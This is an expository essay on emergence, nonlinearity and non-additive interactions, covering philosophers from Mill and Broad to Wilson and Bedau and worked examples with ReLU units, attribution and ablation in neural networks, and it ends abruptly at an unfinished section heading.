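# Nonlinearity, emergence and what non-additive behaviour means for interpreting neural networks

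## What do "linear", "additive" and "emergent" mean?

Philosophers call a feature of a whole emergent when it depends on the parts but has some independence from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* opens with the example of a tornado. At any moment the tornado depends on its dust and debris, but its identity doesn't depend on any particular speck, and people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing particle physics. Emergence is a middle position between dualism, the view that some things don't depend on physical parts at all, and reductionism, the view that the whole has no independence from its parts.

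A tempting test for emergence is to add up what each part would do by itself and compare the total with what the whole does. If they differ, the whole seems to have something extra. John Stuart Mill based his 1843 account of living things on this kind of difference, and the encyclopedia still lists non-linearity among the marks of independence.

The same sum appears in machine learning. A neural network is a program that computes an output from an input through many simple arithmetic steps. Researchers often try to explain an output by dividing it among the inputs or the network's components, but the shares often don't add up to the output.

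People confuse two questions, partly because the key words are ambiguous. The first is whether nonlinearity shows that a system contains something metaphysically new. The second is whether, when an analyst can't divide a network's behaviour into contributions from its components, the network has higher-level features of its own or the analyst has just reached a limit of the method.

### Three functions

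A function is linear if it has two properties, scaling and additivity. Scaling means that multiplying the input by any number multiplies the output by the same number. Additivity means that the output for a sum of two inputs equals the sum of their separate outputs. The function 3x + 2y has both properties. Strictly speaking, 3x + 2y + 5 is not linear, because the 5 doesn't double when x and y do, but machine learning researchers commonly call it linear because its graph is a plane.

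"Additive" also has a second meaning, which matters more for parts and wholes. A function is additive across its parts when it equals a sum of terms that each depend on only one part. The terms can be nonlinear. For example, doubling both inputs of x² + y² quadruples the output, so the function is nonlinear, but it is still additive across x and y because x contributes x² whatever the value of y.

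With xy that stops being true. Raising x by 1 adds y to the output, so the effect of x depends on y. To prove that no functions g and h give xy = g(x) + h(y), set each input to 0 or 1 and compute

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The quantity f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is 0 for any function of the form g(x) + h(y), because g(1), g(0), h(1) and h(0) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. For xy it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Geometrically, it is 0 exactly when a flat plane can pass through all four points. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) builds an interaction detector for neural networks on this calculation.

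Every linear function is additive across its parts, since f(x, y) = f(x, 0) + f(0, y), but x² + y² is also additive in this way and isn't linear. So knowing that a system is nonlinear doesn't tell us whether its parts contribute separately. Some philosophers use "nonlinear" more narrowly. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, the metaphysician Jessica Wilson (2024) counts a complex system as non-linear when its behaviour isn't a "linear or other broadly additive" combination of its components' features. On that usage, x² + y² isn't nonlinear, and an argument from nonlinearity to emergence is an argument from non-additivity.

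When each input takes only two values, the distinction between linear and additive disappears. For example, x² + y² gives the same outputs as x + y when x and y are each 0 or 1. Many experiments on networks compare only two states, a component present and a component absent, so they can't show whether a component's contribution is curved or straight, though they can still detect when contributions don't add.

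In machine learning, that failure is called an interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) define it formally in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. A set of variables interacts in a function f if and only if f cannot be written as a sum of terms, one for each variable in the set, where each term does not depend on its corresponding variable. For two variables, this means that f(x, y) cannot be written as g(x) + h(y), and for three, that f(x, y, z) cannot be written as a(y, z) + b(x, z) + c(x, y).

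Their example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), contains a two-way interaction between x₁ and x₂ and a three-way interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. If three variables have a three-way interaction, every pair of them also interacts, but the converse is false. Every pair interacts in xy + yz + xz, for example, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one variable.

### One unit

A neural network consists of many small, connected computing units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The simplest such function in common use is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

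Take a unit with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so the unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1).

| x | y | Weighted sum, x + y − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 0, the output is 0. Switching on only x or only y leaves it at 0, so neither input contributes anything by itself. Switching on both makes the output 1. The four-corner calculation gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the interaction accounts for the entire output.

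The interaction comes from ReLU. The same calculation on the weighted sums in the third column gives 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0, so the inputs combine additively before ReLU is applied. ReLU leaves three of the four values unchanged but raises the −1 in the top row to 0, and that change produces the whole discrepancy.

Anyone who has the weights, the bias and the rule for ReLU can work out all four of this unit's outputs by hand, so explaining it takes no new laws. The unit is an AND gate. Jurafsky and Martin include it in a small network for XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one input is on. Their network has two intermediate, or "hidden", units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and it subtracts twice the second from the first. The four-corner calculation for XOR gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. On these inputs ReLU(x + y) returns 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is additive, so the −2 comes entirely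 from the AND unit, which has an interaction of 1 and a weight of −2.

That holds more widely, at least in part. Tsang and colleagues prove that in a feedforward network, where signals only travel forward, inputs that interact must feed into some common unit, because adding up separate paths at the output creates no interaction. They also say that inputs which share a unit usually do interact.

A claim that two inputs interact always applies to some range of inputs. The 2020 paper by Tsang and colleagues uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as a standard example of a non-additive function, which it is over all real numbers. When each input is −1 or 1, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which fail the four-corner test. But when each input is 0 or 1, the sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the inputs don't interact.

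### Dividing up the output

Attribution methods give each input or component a number as its share of an output. They need a baseline, a reference value that stands for the input or component being absent (0 for the AND unit above). Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, criticized the most popular methods for scoring inputs one by one and ignoring groups. For example, if a film review contains the words "not good", scoring each word separately misses that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

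In another line of work, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out each step of a computation. In ablation, one of its basic experiments, they remove or replace a component's activity and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

For the AND unit, neither procedure gives contributions that add up to the output. Suppose x and y are the outputs of two earlier units, and both are on. Adding either component alone to the baseline leaves the output at 0, so the contributions are 0 and 0, for a total of 0. Ablating either one alone takes the output from 1 to 0, so the contributions are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. The actual output is 1. Neither experiment contains a mistake, but the two components have a single joint effect, which the first procedure misses and the second counts twice.

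Detecting interactions requires testing components in combination as well as singly. Tsang and colleagues recount in their survey that the statistician Ronald Fisher was already urging this in 1926, because only a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors, gives any information about interactions. Two on/off components require four runs, but a hundred would require 2¹⁰⁰, which is one reason researchers keep returning to methods that score components singly.

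The word "feature" also has different meanings for different writers. In the papers by Tsang and colleagues, a feature is an input variable, such as a word or a patch of an image. For Wilson, it is any property, relation or behaviour of a thing. Researchers who study networks' internals generally mean a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. A unit is a component fixed by the network's architecture, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text).

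A feature need not correspond to a single unit. In the XOR network, a weighted combination of the two hidden units represents the property "exactly one input is on", but neither unit represents it alone. ReLU(x + y) is active when either or both inputs are on, and the AND unit is active only when both are on. Somebody who examined the units separately could miss the property.

### What exists and what anyone can work out

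Emergence can be metaphysical, which concerns what exists, or epistemic, which concerns what people can derive, predict or explain. Someone who says "You could never have predicted that from the parts" might mean, in the metaphysical sense, that the whole has something its parts don't supply. They might also mean, in the epistemic sense, that the prediction is very hard or that nobody has enough information to make it.

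Chaotic systems are hard to predict even though the laws and their present state fix their future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos describes them as deterministic, nonlinear and so sensitive to their starting conditions that prediction suffers.

The philosopher C. D. Broad nevertheless used an epistemic test for a metaphysical condition. In 1925 he wrote that the characteristic properties of an emergent whole cannot, even in theory, be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. He included "even in theory" to rule out cases where we simply don't know enough. But the test still depends heavily on what counts as "complete knowledge of the parts". You can't deduce what the AND unit does with x and y together if you only know what it does with each alone, but you can easily do so if you also know how it combines its inputs.

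The statistician Cosma Shalizi presses this point in an online notebook also titled *Emergent Properties*. He writes that sane reductionists don't deny that things interact. He argues that if we may deduce the behaviour of the whole only from the properties of its parts, emergence is everywhere and means little, since even pressure and volume would qualify. If we may also use the relations between the parts, a claim of emergence becomes more substantive. This seems right, and it rules out the AND unit as an example of emergence, because the unit's weights and bias are facts about how the inputs relate.

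Wilson rejects all epistemic tests for the stronger sort of emergence, because prediction or explanation can also fail in artificial complex systems where nothing fundamentally new is involved. One of her examples is Conway's *Game of Life*, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. She instead defines emergence by causal powers. She uses "power" in a deliberately neutral sense, to mean whatever having a feature lets a thing bring about. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls to the ground because it has mass.

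On Wilson's account, a feature is strongly emergent when it depends at each moment on a physical base and has at least one power that the base lacks. Strong emergence conflicts with physicalism, the view that everything in nature depends completely on the physical, because some physical effects would then lack a purely physical cause. A feature is weakly emergent when it depends on a physical base in the same way but has only some of the base's powers. Wilson counts having fewer powers as a kind of independence because the powers the feature has are the ones that make the difference to the effect. For example, if a different physical state had realised my thirst, I would still have reached for the drink. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism. Other philosophers use "weak emergence" differently, notably Mark Bedau, who applies it to behaviour that one can derive only by simulation.

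In Wilson's definitions, the base is a feature of the whole arrangement of parts, including their relations, rather than of any single part. Powers that come merely from putting the parts together therefore already belong to the base. For the AND unit, we should compare the unit's behaviour with the complete arrangement of two active inputs, two weights, a bias and ReLU, rather than compare "both inputs on" with each input by itself. That arrangement already has the power to produce a 1, so by this standard the interaction is real but adds nothing to the base.

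A large network is harder to follow than one unit, but in principle its outputs still come from arithmetic on weights that its developers have on file. Strong emergence is therefore an unlikely explanation when an attribution doesn't add up. A more modest and practical question is still open, which is whether a network contains higher-level features that predict and control its behaviour without further detail about the units that realise them. Non-additivity alone isn't enough to show that it does, because the AND unit is also non-additive and has no meaningful higher level.

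## Why was failure to add up first taken as the mark of emergence?

The idea comes from a chapter about causes in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), where Mill examined what happens when several causes act at once. In what he called the mechanical mode, the joint effect is the sum of the effects each cause would have had by itself. He named this principle the Composition of Causes, after the rule for combining forces in physics.

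His model was two forces pushing one body. Suppose one push would move a boat 3 metres north in a certain time, and another would move it 4 metres east in the same time. If both act together for that time, the boat ends up 3 metres north and 4 metres east, the same place it would reach if the pushes acted one after the other.

In the chemical mode, the joint effect of several causes is not the sum of their separate effects. Mill's example was water, which has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the reaction between sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid. Each is corrosive, but together they produce table salt and water, a result that adding their separate effects would not give.

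Mill called the effects and laws of the mechanical mode homopathic and those of the chemical mode heteropathic. He believed chemistry and biology both had heteropathic laws. He wrote that "no mere summing up of the separate actions" of a living body's elements would ever amount to what the body does.

He didn't think living things therefore escape the laws of physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Newton's law F = ma doesn't specify where the force F comes from. If living bodies exert forces of their own, those forces go into the total along with gravity and any others, and the equation still holds.

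George Henry Lewes gave "emergence" its philosophical sense in 1875, when he divided effects into resultants and emergents. Mill hadn't used the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, one can calculate a resultant by adding or subtracting its causes. An object's weight, for example, is the sum of the weights of its parts. An emergent can't be calculated this way because it is different in kind from its causes. Lewes's example was mental properties, which arise from neural processes but don't belong to the parts of those processes.

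Lewes's definition combines non-additivity with a difference in kind, but an effect can have the first without the second. The output of the AND unit, for example, isn't the sum of what its inputs do separately, but it is a number just as they are.

### Broad's stricter test

C. D. Broad, the last major figure among the British emergentists, defined his position against a view he called mechanism. On the purest version of this view, there is one kind of matter, and each particle obeys the same elementary law however large the group it belongs to. The behaviour of any group then follows, by a single law of composition, from how its particles are arranged and how each would behave alone.

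This law of composition can be any rule that holds everywhere, not just addition. Broad's test requires that nobody could deduce the property even in theory, so it is harder to pass than Mill's. A whole that doesn't equal the sum of its parts still fails Broad's test if a law of composition from lower levels gives its behaviour.

Where a property does pass, Broad thought that a "trans-ordinal" law connects it to the level below. He saw nothing mysterious in such laws. Once scientists have found one, they can use it like any other law to make predictions and design experiments. But they can't find it without first observing an example of the whole. Even a "mathematical archangel", who knew everything about the structure of matter and could do any calculation, would need to observe one.

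Broad thought that chemical compounds were emergent as far as anyone knew, but he accepted that they would stop counting as emergent if someone derived their behaviour from physics. He was more confident that experienced qualities such as colour were emergent. He argued that someone couldn't form the concept of blue without having seen it, however much they knew about the physics of light.

### From a wrong sum to a new law

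Put in steps, the inference from non-additivity to emergence goes like this:

1. The parts together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.
2. The laws that govern the parts predict the sum, so those laws don't account for the effect.
3. Something must account for it, so a further law or power is at work, and it operates only when the parts are together.

An argument from failure to add up can be sound. Suppose physicists know of two forces, of 3 and 4 newtons, acting in the same direction on a 1-kilogram object. If the object accelerates as though the force were 9 newtons, they should look for another 2 newtons. The argument depends on whether the laws of the parts predict a sum, which they do here because forces add.

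Mechanics was the most successful science in Mill's time, and it combined causes by adding them, so it was reasonable to expect the same elsewhere. Chemists knew what many reactions produced, but nobody could derive those products from physics. There were also no computers to show how simple rules can produce complicated results, so when effects didn't add up, the rules themselves seemed to have failed.

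Emergentism also offered a way out of a dispute about life. Mechanists held that physics and chemistry fully explain organisms, while vitalists held that organisms contain some extra substance or directing principle. If new laws apply to certain arrangements of ordinary matter, a biologist can reject mechanism without accepting vitalism. Wilson, too, calls the emergentists' view of nonlinearity reasonable for its time.

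### Two pulls on one probe

Newton's theory of gravity already contained a counterexample to the assumption that laws of the parts predict a sum. If a small probe is at rest near two heavy bodies, A and B, each body gives it an acceleration of GM/d², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the body's mass and d is its distance from the probe. The probe's total acceleration is exactly the sum of these two accelerations.

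Let A be 10 units to the right of the probe, with GM = 100, and let B be 20 units to the right, with GM = 400. Each then gives the probe a starting acceleration of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, A and B stay still. Applying Newton's law from one moment to the next gives these results:

| Bodies present | Acceleration at the start | Distance moved by time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 2.16 |
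| B only | 1 | 2.07 |
| Both | 2 | 4.55 |

The four-corner calculation gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the accelerations, so they add. For the distances it gives 4.55 − 2.16 − 2.07 + 0 = 0.32, so they don't.

The extra 0.32 arises because B's pull brings the probe closer to A, and gravity is stronger at shorter distances. By time 2, A is pulling with an acceleration of about 3.4, but if B had been absent it would have been pulling with only 1.6. For short times t, the gap between the true distance and the sum is roughly

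(pq′ + qp′)t⁴/24,

where p and q are the starting accelerations due to A and B, and p′ and q′ are the rates at which those accelerations grow as the probe moves. Each term multiplies one body's pull by the growth of the other's. If neither pull varied with position, there would be no gap, which is why the distances add for Mill's boat.

In a full three-body problem, A and B would move too, so all the distances that determine the pulls would keep changing. The forces would still add exactly at each instant, but each body's path would not be the sum of the paths it would follow in two-body systems. Newton's law for pairs, applied repeatedly, accounts for the whole discrepancy without any additional force.

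Mill could fairly reply that this is the mechanical mode, because the effects he had in mind were forces, and the forces do add. But then a failure to add means little until someone specifies what should add. Water's observable properties differ from those of hydrogen and oxygen, but these properties are outcomes, like the probe's 4.55, so the difference doesn't show whether the forces between the particles add. Broad's test handles the probe better, since anyone who knows how gravity works between pairs of bodies can deduce where the probe will go.

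### Chemistry without new laws

The emergentists' best examples came from chemistry, but these stopped supporting their case soon after Broad's book appeared. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule. The molecule has less energy than two separate atoms, so the atoms' energies don't add up to the molecule's. But as with the probe, this non-additive outcome follows from a law whose terms do add, since the equation Heitler and London started from is a sum of terms for the motions of the particles and the electrical forces between pairs of them.

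Brian McLaughlin's 1992 paper *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* is the standard history of this decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it in explaining how quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry wore away the boundaries between levels that Broad had thought fundamental. On this account, emergentism was a coherent theory that turned out to lack evidence. Chemists discovered that existing laws could produce compounds that are not sums of their elements.

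A second challenge came from the study of complex systems, which grew rapidly from the 1970s. Wilson argues that discovering and building such systems undermined the inference from nonlinearity to fundamental novelty, because many are nonlinear but clearly involve no new powers, interactions or laws.

Conway's *Game of Life* shows that non-additivity doesn't guarantee a new law. At each step, an empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, so one or two live neighbours have no effect, and adding a fourth to three keeps the cell off. The neighbours' contributions are far from additive, but the programmer wrote the rule and knows that there is no other.

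It doesn't rule out that some complex systems have new powers, and Wilson leaves that possibility open. Anyone who wants to argue that they do needs a different kind of evidence.

### When the books don't balance

That depends on what counts as a new power. Wilson calls a feature strongly emergent only if, on a particular occasion, an instance of it has at least one power that its physical base lacks.

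An obvious objection is that the base always has the supposedly new power too. If a brain state P guarantees a mental state S, and S makes an arm move, then P can make the arm move by way of S. Philosophers call this the collapse objection.

Wilson's preferred reply treats powers as relative to the fundamental interactions that ground them. Relative to gravity alone, for example, a magnet has no power to attract pins. In the same way, P might lack a power relative to all the physical interactions and have it only once we include a further, non-physical one. On this version of the theory, strong emergence involves a new fundamental interaction that operates only when matter reaches a certain complexity.

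Wilson thinks that physicists could find evidence of such an interaction in an apparent violation of a conservation law, and regards this test as a recognisable descendant of the old criterion. Like Mill's test, it involves adding things up and looking for a discrepancy. But physicists have strong independent reasons to think that the total energy of an isolated system stays the same, and nobody has such a reason to think that distances or chemical properties should add. The probe's distances don't add, but its energy shows no discrepancy, because at every moment the energy of its motion equals the energy that the two pulls have supplied.

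Wilson's precedent is beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, conservation of energy and momentum would give the electron the same energy every time a given kind of nucleus decayed. Experimenters instead found a spread of energies, nearly all of them too low, so some energy seemed to disappear. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried it away, and Enrico Fermi soon developed a theory of what physicists now call the weak interaction, which produces this particle and the electron together. Wilson argues that because a nucleus is complex, scientists evidently have no objection in principle to fundamental interactions that belong to complex configurations.

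The example shows physicists responding to an imbalance by adding something fundamental to their theory, which supports the first half of her case. It supports the second half less well, because strong emergence would need an interaction that acts only once matter becomes complex. The weak interaction also makes muons decay, and a muon is a heavier relative of the electron with no known parts.

Wilson applies the conservation-law criterion and finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems that don't involve minds. She thinks the case is less clear for some mental phenomena.

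### Is there any evidence for strong emergence?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for strong emergence. Wilson calls this overstated. She argues that we experience ourselves as choosing freely, that nobody has given a good reason to reject this experience, and that the kind of freedom we seem to experience would be strongly emergent.

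McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, stands by his claim. He still accepts that forces exerted only by complex configurations are coherent and that their existence is an empirical question. But he adds an argument from quantum field theory, drawing on the physicist Sean Carroll. In that theory, fields interact directly only at single points in space and time, whereas a force that belonged to a whole brain would involve an entire region at once. McLaughlin argues that physicists could add a new particle or an ordinary new force to the theory, but that a configurational force would refute it. The theory has enormous experimental support, and brains fall well within the range of energies it covers.

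McLaughlin also thinks Wilson's definition needs tightening. On some views of causation, a mental event could have a new mental effect but no new physical one. Strong emergence would then be compatible with every physical effect having a sufficient physical cause, which Wilson doesn't intend. McLaughlin suggests requiring at least one physical effect that the base lacks.

Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, gave four replies to the argument from field theory. First, interactions at exact points are a textbook simplification. The mathematics requires physicists to average a field over a small region, and the theory in its usual form leaves open what happens at the shortest distances. Second, physicists have studied versions with nonlocal interactions since the 1940s. Third, a strongly emergent feature need not send any influence faster than light, because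 it could involve a new field that interacts with the others much as known fields do. Fourth, particle experiments involve only a few particles at a time, as Carroll acknowledges. Anyone who assumes that particles in a brain obey the same equations is therefore assuming that no new interaction appears there, which is the point in dispute.

I think the first two replies are weaker than Wilson needs, because uncertainty about very short distances is little reason to expect an interaction that spans a brain.

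The reply about experiments is stronger, since nobody has checked the equations particle by particle inside a brain, but it shows only that strong emergence remains possible. The positive evidence is still the experience of choosing, and McLaughlin thinks the support for quantum field theory easily outweighs it. Neither of them treats a failure to add up as evidence of a new power.

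## Can nonlinearity mark a weaker, physical kind of emergence?

Even if non-additive behaviour isn't evidence of new fundamental powers, it might still indicate a kind of emergence that physicalists can accept. Wilson describes a shift from treating nonlinearity as a criterion of strong emergence to treating it as a criterion of weak emergence. But philosophers mean different things by weak emergence. Mark Bedau's version concerns how someone could derive what a system does, while Wilson's concerns what the system's features can cause.

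### Derivable only by simulation

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, starts with a very broad category, nominal emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have but its parts can't. A circle's shape is nominally emergent because the circle consists of points, and a single point has no shape. Anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can derive at once that they form a circle, but weak emergence requires a longer derivation.

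Bedau considers systems whose large-scale states are just arrangements of small parts. Each part changes by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. One can always work out what such a system will do by simulating it, which means repeatedly applying the rule to every part. Sometimes there is also a short cut, such as a formula that gives the state at any later time directly. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the complete small-scale facts, but only by simulation.

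Bedau compares several grids of cells that are each alive or dead. In *Spreading Life*, a dead cell comes alive if at least one of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. Each living cell therefore grows into a square that widens at a constant rate, and anyone can predict what the grid will look like after a million steps. In Conway's *Game of Life*, such predictions are often impossible. One pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, expands and throws off debris, and nobody can tell from the rule alone whether it will grow forever. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

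He denies that this depends on human limitations. Even an imaginary, extremely fast calculator would have to go through every step. It matters only whether a short cut exists, not whether anyone has found one.

Bedau attributes the lack of short cuts to large numbers of nonlinear, context-dependent interactions between the parts. Linear systems have a short cut. If a linear rule takes a system of n parts forward one step, the rule can be written as an n × n table of numbers, and combining it with itself gives a table of the same size for two steps. Ten such doublings give the table for 1,024 steps, which is still n × n. Nonlinear rules usually get more complicated when combined. For example, applying x² + 1 ten times gives a polynomial of degree 1,024.

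But non-additive rules can have shortcuts too. In *Spreading Life*, one live neighbour is enough to bring a dead cell to life, and a second has no further effect. The four-corner calculation for two neighbours gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so their contributions don't add. Yet Bedau finds no weak emergence in *Spreading Life*, because its future is so easy to derive.

### Patterns and noise

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition includes too much. A grid might pass from one patternless arrangement to another in a way that one can derive only by simulation, and the final noise would then be weakly emergent. She therefore adds a second condition, that the state must be algorithmically compressible. This means that some description shorter than a cell-by-cell list reproduces it exactly. A chequerboard of a million cells is compressible because a very short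 program can print it. A million coin tosses almost certainly aren't. (Berenstain also calls the rules of the *Game of Life* linear, which is a mistake, since the neighbours' contributions don't add.)

Wilson's more basic objection is that even a state that takes a long time to derive from its parts may be nothing more than those parts in an arrangement. The lack of a short cut is then a fact about derivations, not about what exists. She doesn't think it helps to add that the state has a pattern, because the pattern might also be nothing more than the arranged parts.

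Berenstain replies that some limits on derivation reflect the world. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alan Baker. The fact that an irrational number can't be written as a ratio of two whole numbers is about the number, not anyone's mathematical ability. Compressibility can be similarly objective. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and changing the computer changes this length by at most a fixed amount. She argues that when a limit applies to every possible observer, a metaphysical fact probably explains it.

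This is a good answer to anyone who thinks weak emergence depends on human abilities, but a weaker answer to Wilson, because a fact can be objective without involving anything over and above the parts. Bedau says that weakly emergent phenomena reduce to small-scale phenomena, both in what they are and in what they cause. The autonomy he claims for them is mainly explanatory. He and Wilson therefore disagree more about how much independence emergence requires than about what happens in the *Game of Life*.

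Berenstain's extra condition also excludes less than she wants. One case that worries her is a grid that starts in an orderly state and ends up looking random. But "start with this pattern and apply this rule 10,000 times" is a short program that prints the final state exactly, so the state is compressible by Kolmogorov's measure, however disorderly it looks. The condition excludes noise only if the grid was already noisy at the start.

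### Fewer powers, fewer variables

On Wilson's own account, a weakly emergent feature has only some of the powers of its physical base. The account is partly a reply to an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose a brain state underlies someone's thirst and is enough by itself to make them reach for a glass of water. The thirst then seems unnecessary as a cause. If it also causes the reaching, the reaching has two complete causes, as a window's breaking does when two rocks hit it at the same moment. Kim concluded that the thirst must be the brain state itself.

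Wilson replies that two features can share one power. The thirst's power to cause the reaching is also one of the brain state's powers, so the reaching is caused only once. But the brain state has other powers, such as the power to produce a particular reading on a scanner. Since the two features don't have all the same powers, they can't be the same feature.

In a review of Wilson's book *Metaphysical Emergence*, Ney (2022) doubts that this blocks reduction. If powers make a property what it is, and all the powers of thirst are physical, then thirst seems to reduce to something physical. Wilson treats this objection as a denial that higher-level properties exist, but Ney accepts that they exist and disputes only that they are irreducible. Listing the powers can't settle whether they are irreducible, because both sides could agree on the list.

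Wilson also has a version of weak emergence based on degrees of freedom, the independent numbers needed to specify a system's state. Emery (2024) explains in *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics* that an entity is weakly emergent in this sense if at least one of its states takes fewer degrees of freedom to specify than the corresponding state of its parts. This applies only to states on which the entity's law-governed behaviour depends.

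One of Wilson's examples is an electrically charged metal sphere. The electric field of a loose collection of charged particles depends on all of them, but the field of the sphere depends only on the charges at its surface. Similarly, the motion of a ball doesn't depend on the spins of the quantum particles inside it.

Wilson uses the loss of degrees of freedom to reply to the reductionist. We can't apply the laws that govern atoms if we know only where a ball is and how fast it is moving, because applying them requires information about each atom. So the state of the ball can follow from the state of its atoms without being the kind of state those laws govern.

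Emery asks how irrelevant the details must be for something to be weakly emergent. Charges inside the metal sphere make no difference at all to its field. The atoms in and around a coffee mug normally make no difference to where it sits, but there is a tiny chance that they will move in a way that lifts it off the table. If it is enough that a detail very probably won't matter, weak emergence comes in degrees, and a school bus is more emergent than a mug because its atoms are even less likely to lift it.

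Wilson considers three existing arguments that complex systems are weakly emergent:

- Bedau's argument appeals to incompressibility, the lack of a short cut.
- Sandra Mitchell's appeals to self-organisation, as when birds that respond to one another form a flock.
- Robert Batterman's appeals to asymptotic singularities, which are points where a quantity in a theory becomes infinite or changes abruptly as some limit is approached.

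Wilson concludes that all three fall short because they leave some reductionist strategies open. A reductionist could reply that a long derivation from the parts is still a derivation from them. They could also say that a flock is just the birds in their relations, since Wilson's own view of levels allows large numbers of parts in complicated relations to count as lower-level. And they could argue that a singularity belongs to the mathematics of infinitely many particles, while real objects contain only finitely many.

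She thinks all three cases become more promising when one looks for eliminated degrees of freedom. Near the critical points where singularities appear, materials with very different microscopic structures behave alike, which means that many of the microscopic details must be irrelevant. In the *Game of Life*, patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. As long as a glider meets nothing, one can predict its path from its position, direction and stage in a four-step cycle, without tracking every cell.

 

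The philosophers Morrison and Lamb object that complex systems have more degrees of freedom than their parts, not fewer. For example, iron can become magnetised when it cools below a critical temperature, and physicists then need a new variable, an "order parameter", to describe it. Wilson replies that systems like those Batterman discusses have also lost degrees of freedom relative to their parts, which is enough for weak emergence. The iron example supports her, because although cold iron needs one more variable than hot iron, its magnetisation is just the total of its atoms' magnetism and so adds nothing to a full description of the atoms. If the new variable were independent of the parts, the iron might be strongly emergent. Emery suggests a matching definition of strong emergence, in which a system has strictly more degrees of freedom than its parts.

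### Do convection rolls control the fluid?

Some philosophers think nonlinear systems support a bolder conclusion. Their standard example is a thin layer of liquid heated from below. *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* explains that the warm liquid at the bottom is lighter and tends to rise, while viscosity resists the movement. If the temperature difference is small, heat passes upwards and the liquid stays still. Above a critical difference, the liquid starts to turn over in long parallel rolls. Nonlinearity matters here because a linear approximation predicts when the rolls will start but not when they will stop growing.

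Bishop (2011), in *Fluid convection, constraint and causation*, uses the rolls to examine top-down constraint. The rolls consist of moving liquid, but once they exist, each small parcel of liquid has to move with its roll. Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, sets out the larger view behind this, that fundamental laws only fix a range of possible behaviours and the wider context determines which one occurs. On this view, the context includes the container, the supply of heat and the rolls themselves, so facts about the parcels are necessary but not sufficient for what the whole does.

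If the parcels' motion produces the roll and the roll produces the parcels' motion, the motion seems to cause itself. Bishop avoids this by treating the roll as a formal cause, which gives the motion its structure instead of bringing it about. Reductionists have a simpler answer, which Schmietendorf develops from Bedau's account. On this view, the roll at one moment is just all the parcels moving together, and nothing causes itself because their combined motion only affects where each parcel goes next.

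Bishop is right that the equations for the liquid don't determine what happens without the shape of the container, the heating and the initial motion. But reductionists can include all of these in their starting facts. A simulation with the right equations and conditions then produces the rolls without any extra term for them, so the rolls don't seem to determine anything that the other facts leave undetermined. Schmietendorf calls the claim that they do speculative, and says that the current debate tends to favour reductionist readings but is far from settled.

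Gillett (2025), in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science*, finds a similar dispute across the sciences. Both sides accept that scientists can explain wholes by their parts. Fundamentalists, as he calls them, assume that parts obey the same laws in all conditions. His Mutualists think that parts of some complex wholes behave in ways that the laws of simpler systems don't cover, and that the whole determines this behaviour. His examples of unsolved cases include electrons in superconductors and proteins in cells.

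Gillett's distinction makes the emergentist slogan "Parts behave differently in wholes" easier to test. A parcel of liquid in a convection roll moves differently from one in still liquid, but the same equations govern both. Convection therefore fits the slogan but doesn't support Mutualism, which requires parts to depart from the laws that hold in simpler systems.

Heil argues in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* that people who appeal to emergence mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. This is a fair warning about Gillett's unsolved cases, since chemical bonds were also unexplained until physicists had quantum mechanics. It applies less to Bedau's weakly emergent states, which always have an explanation, even if it is a long one. Heil also complains that rival accounts of emergence seem to be about entirely different phenomena, and two simple mechanical systems suggest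 he has a point.

### One pendulum and two masses

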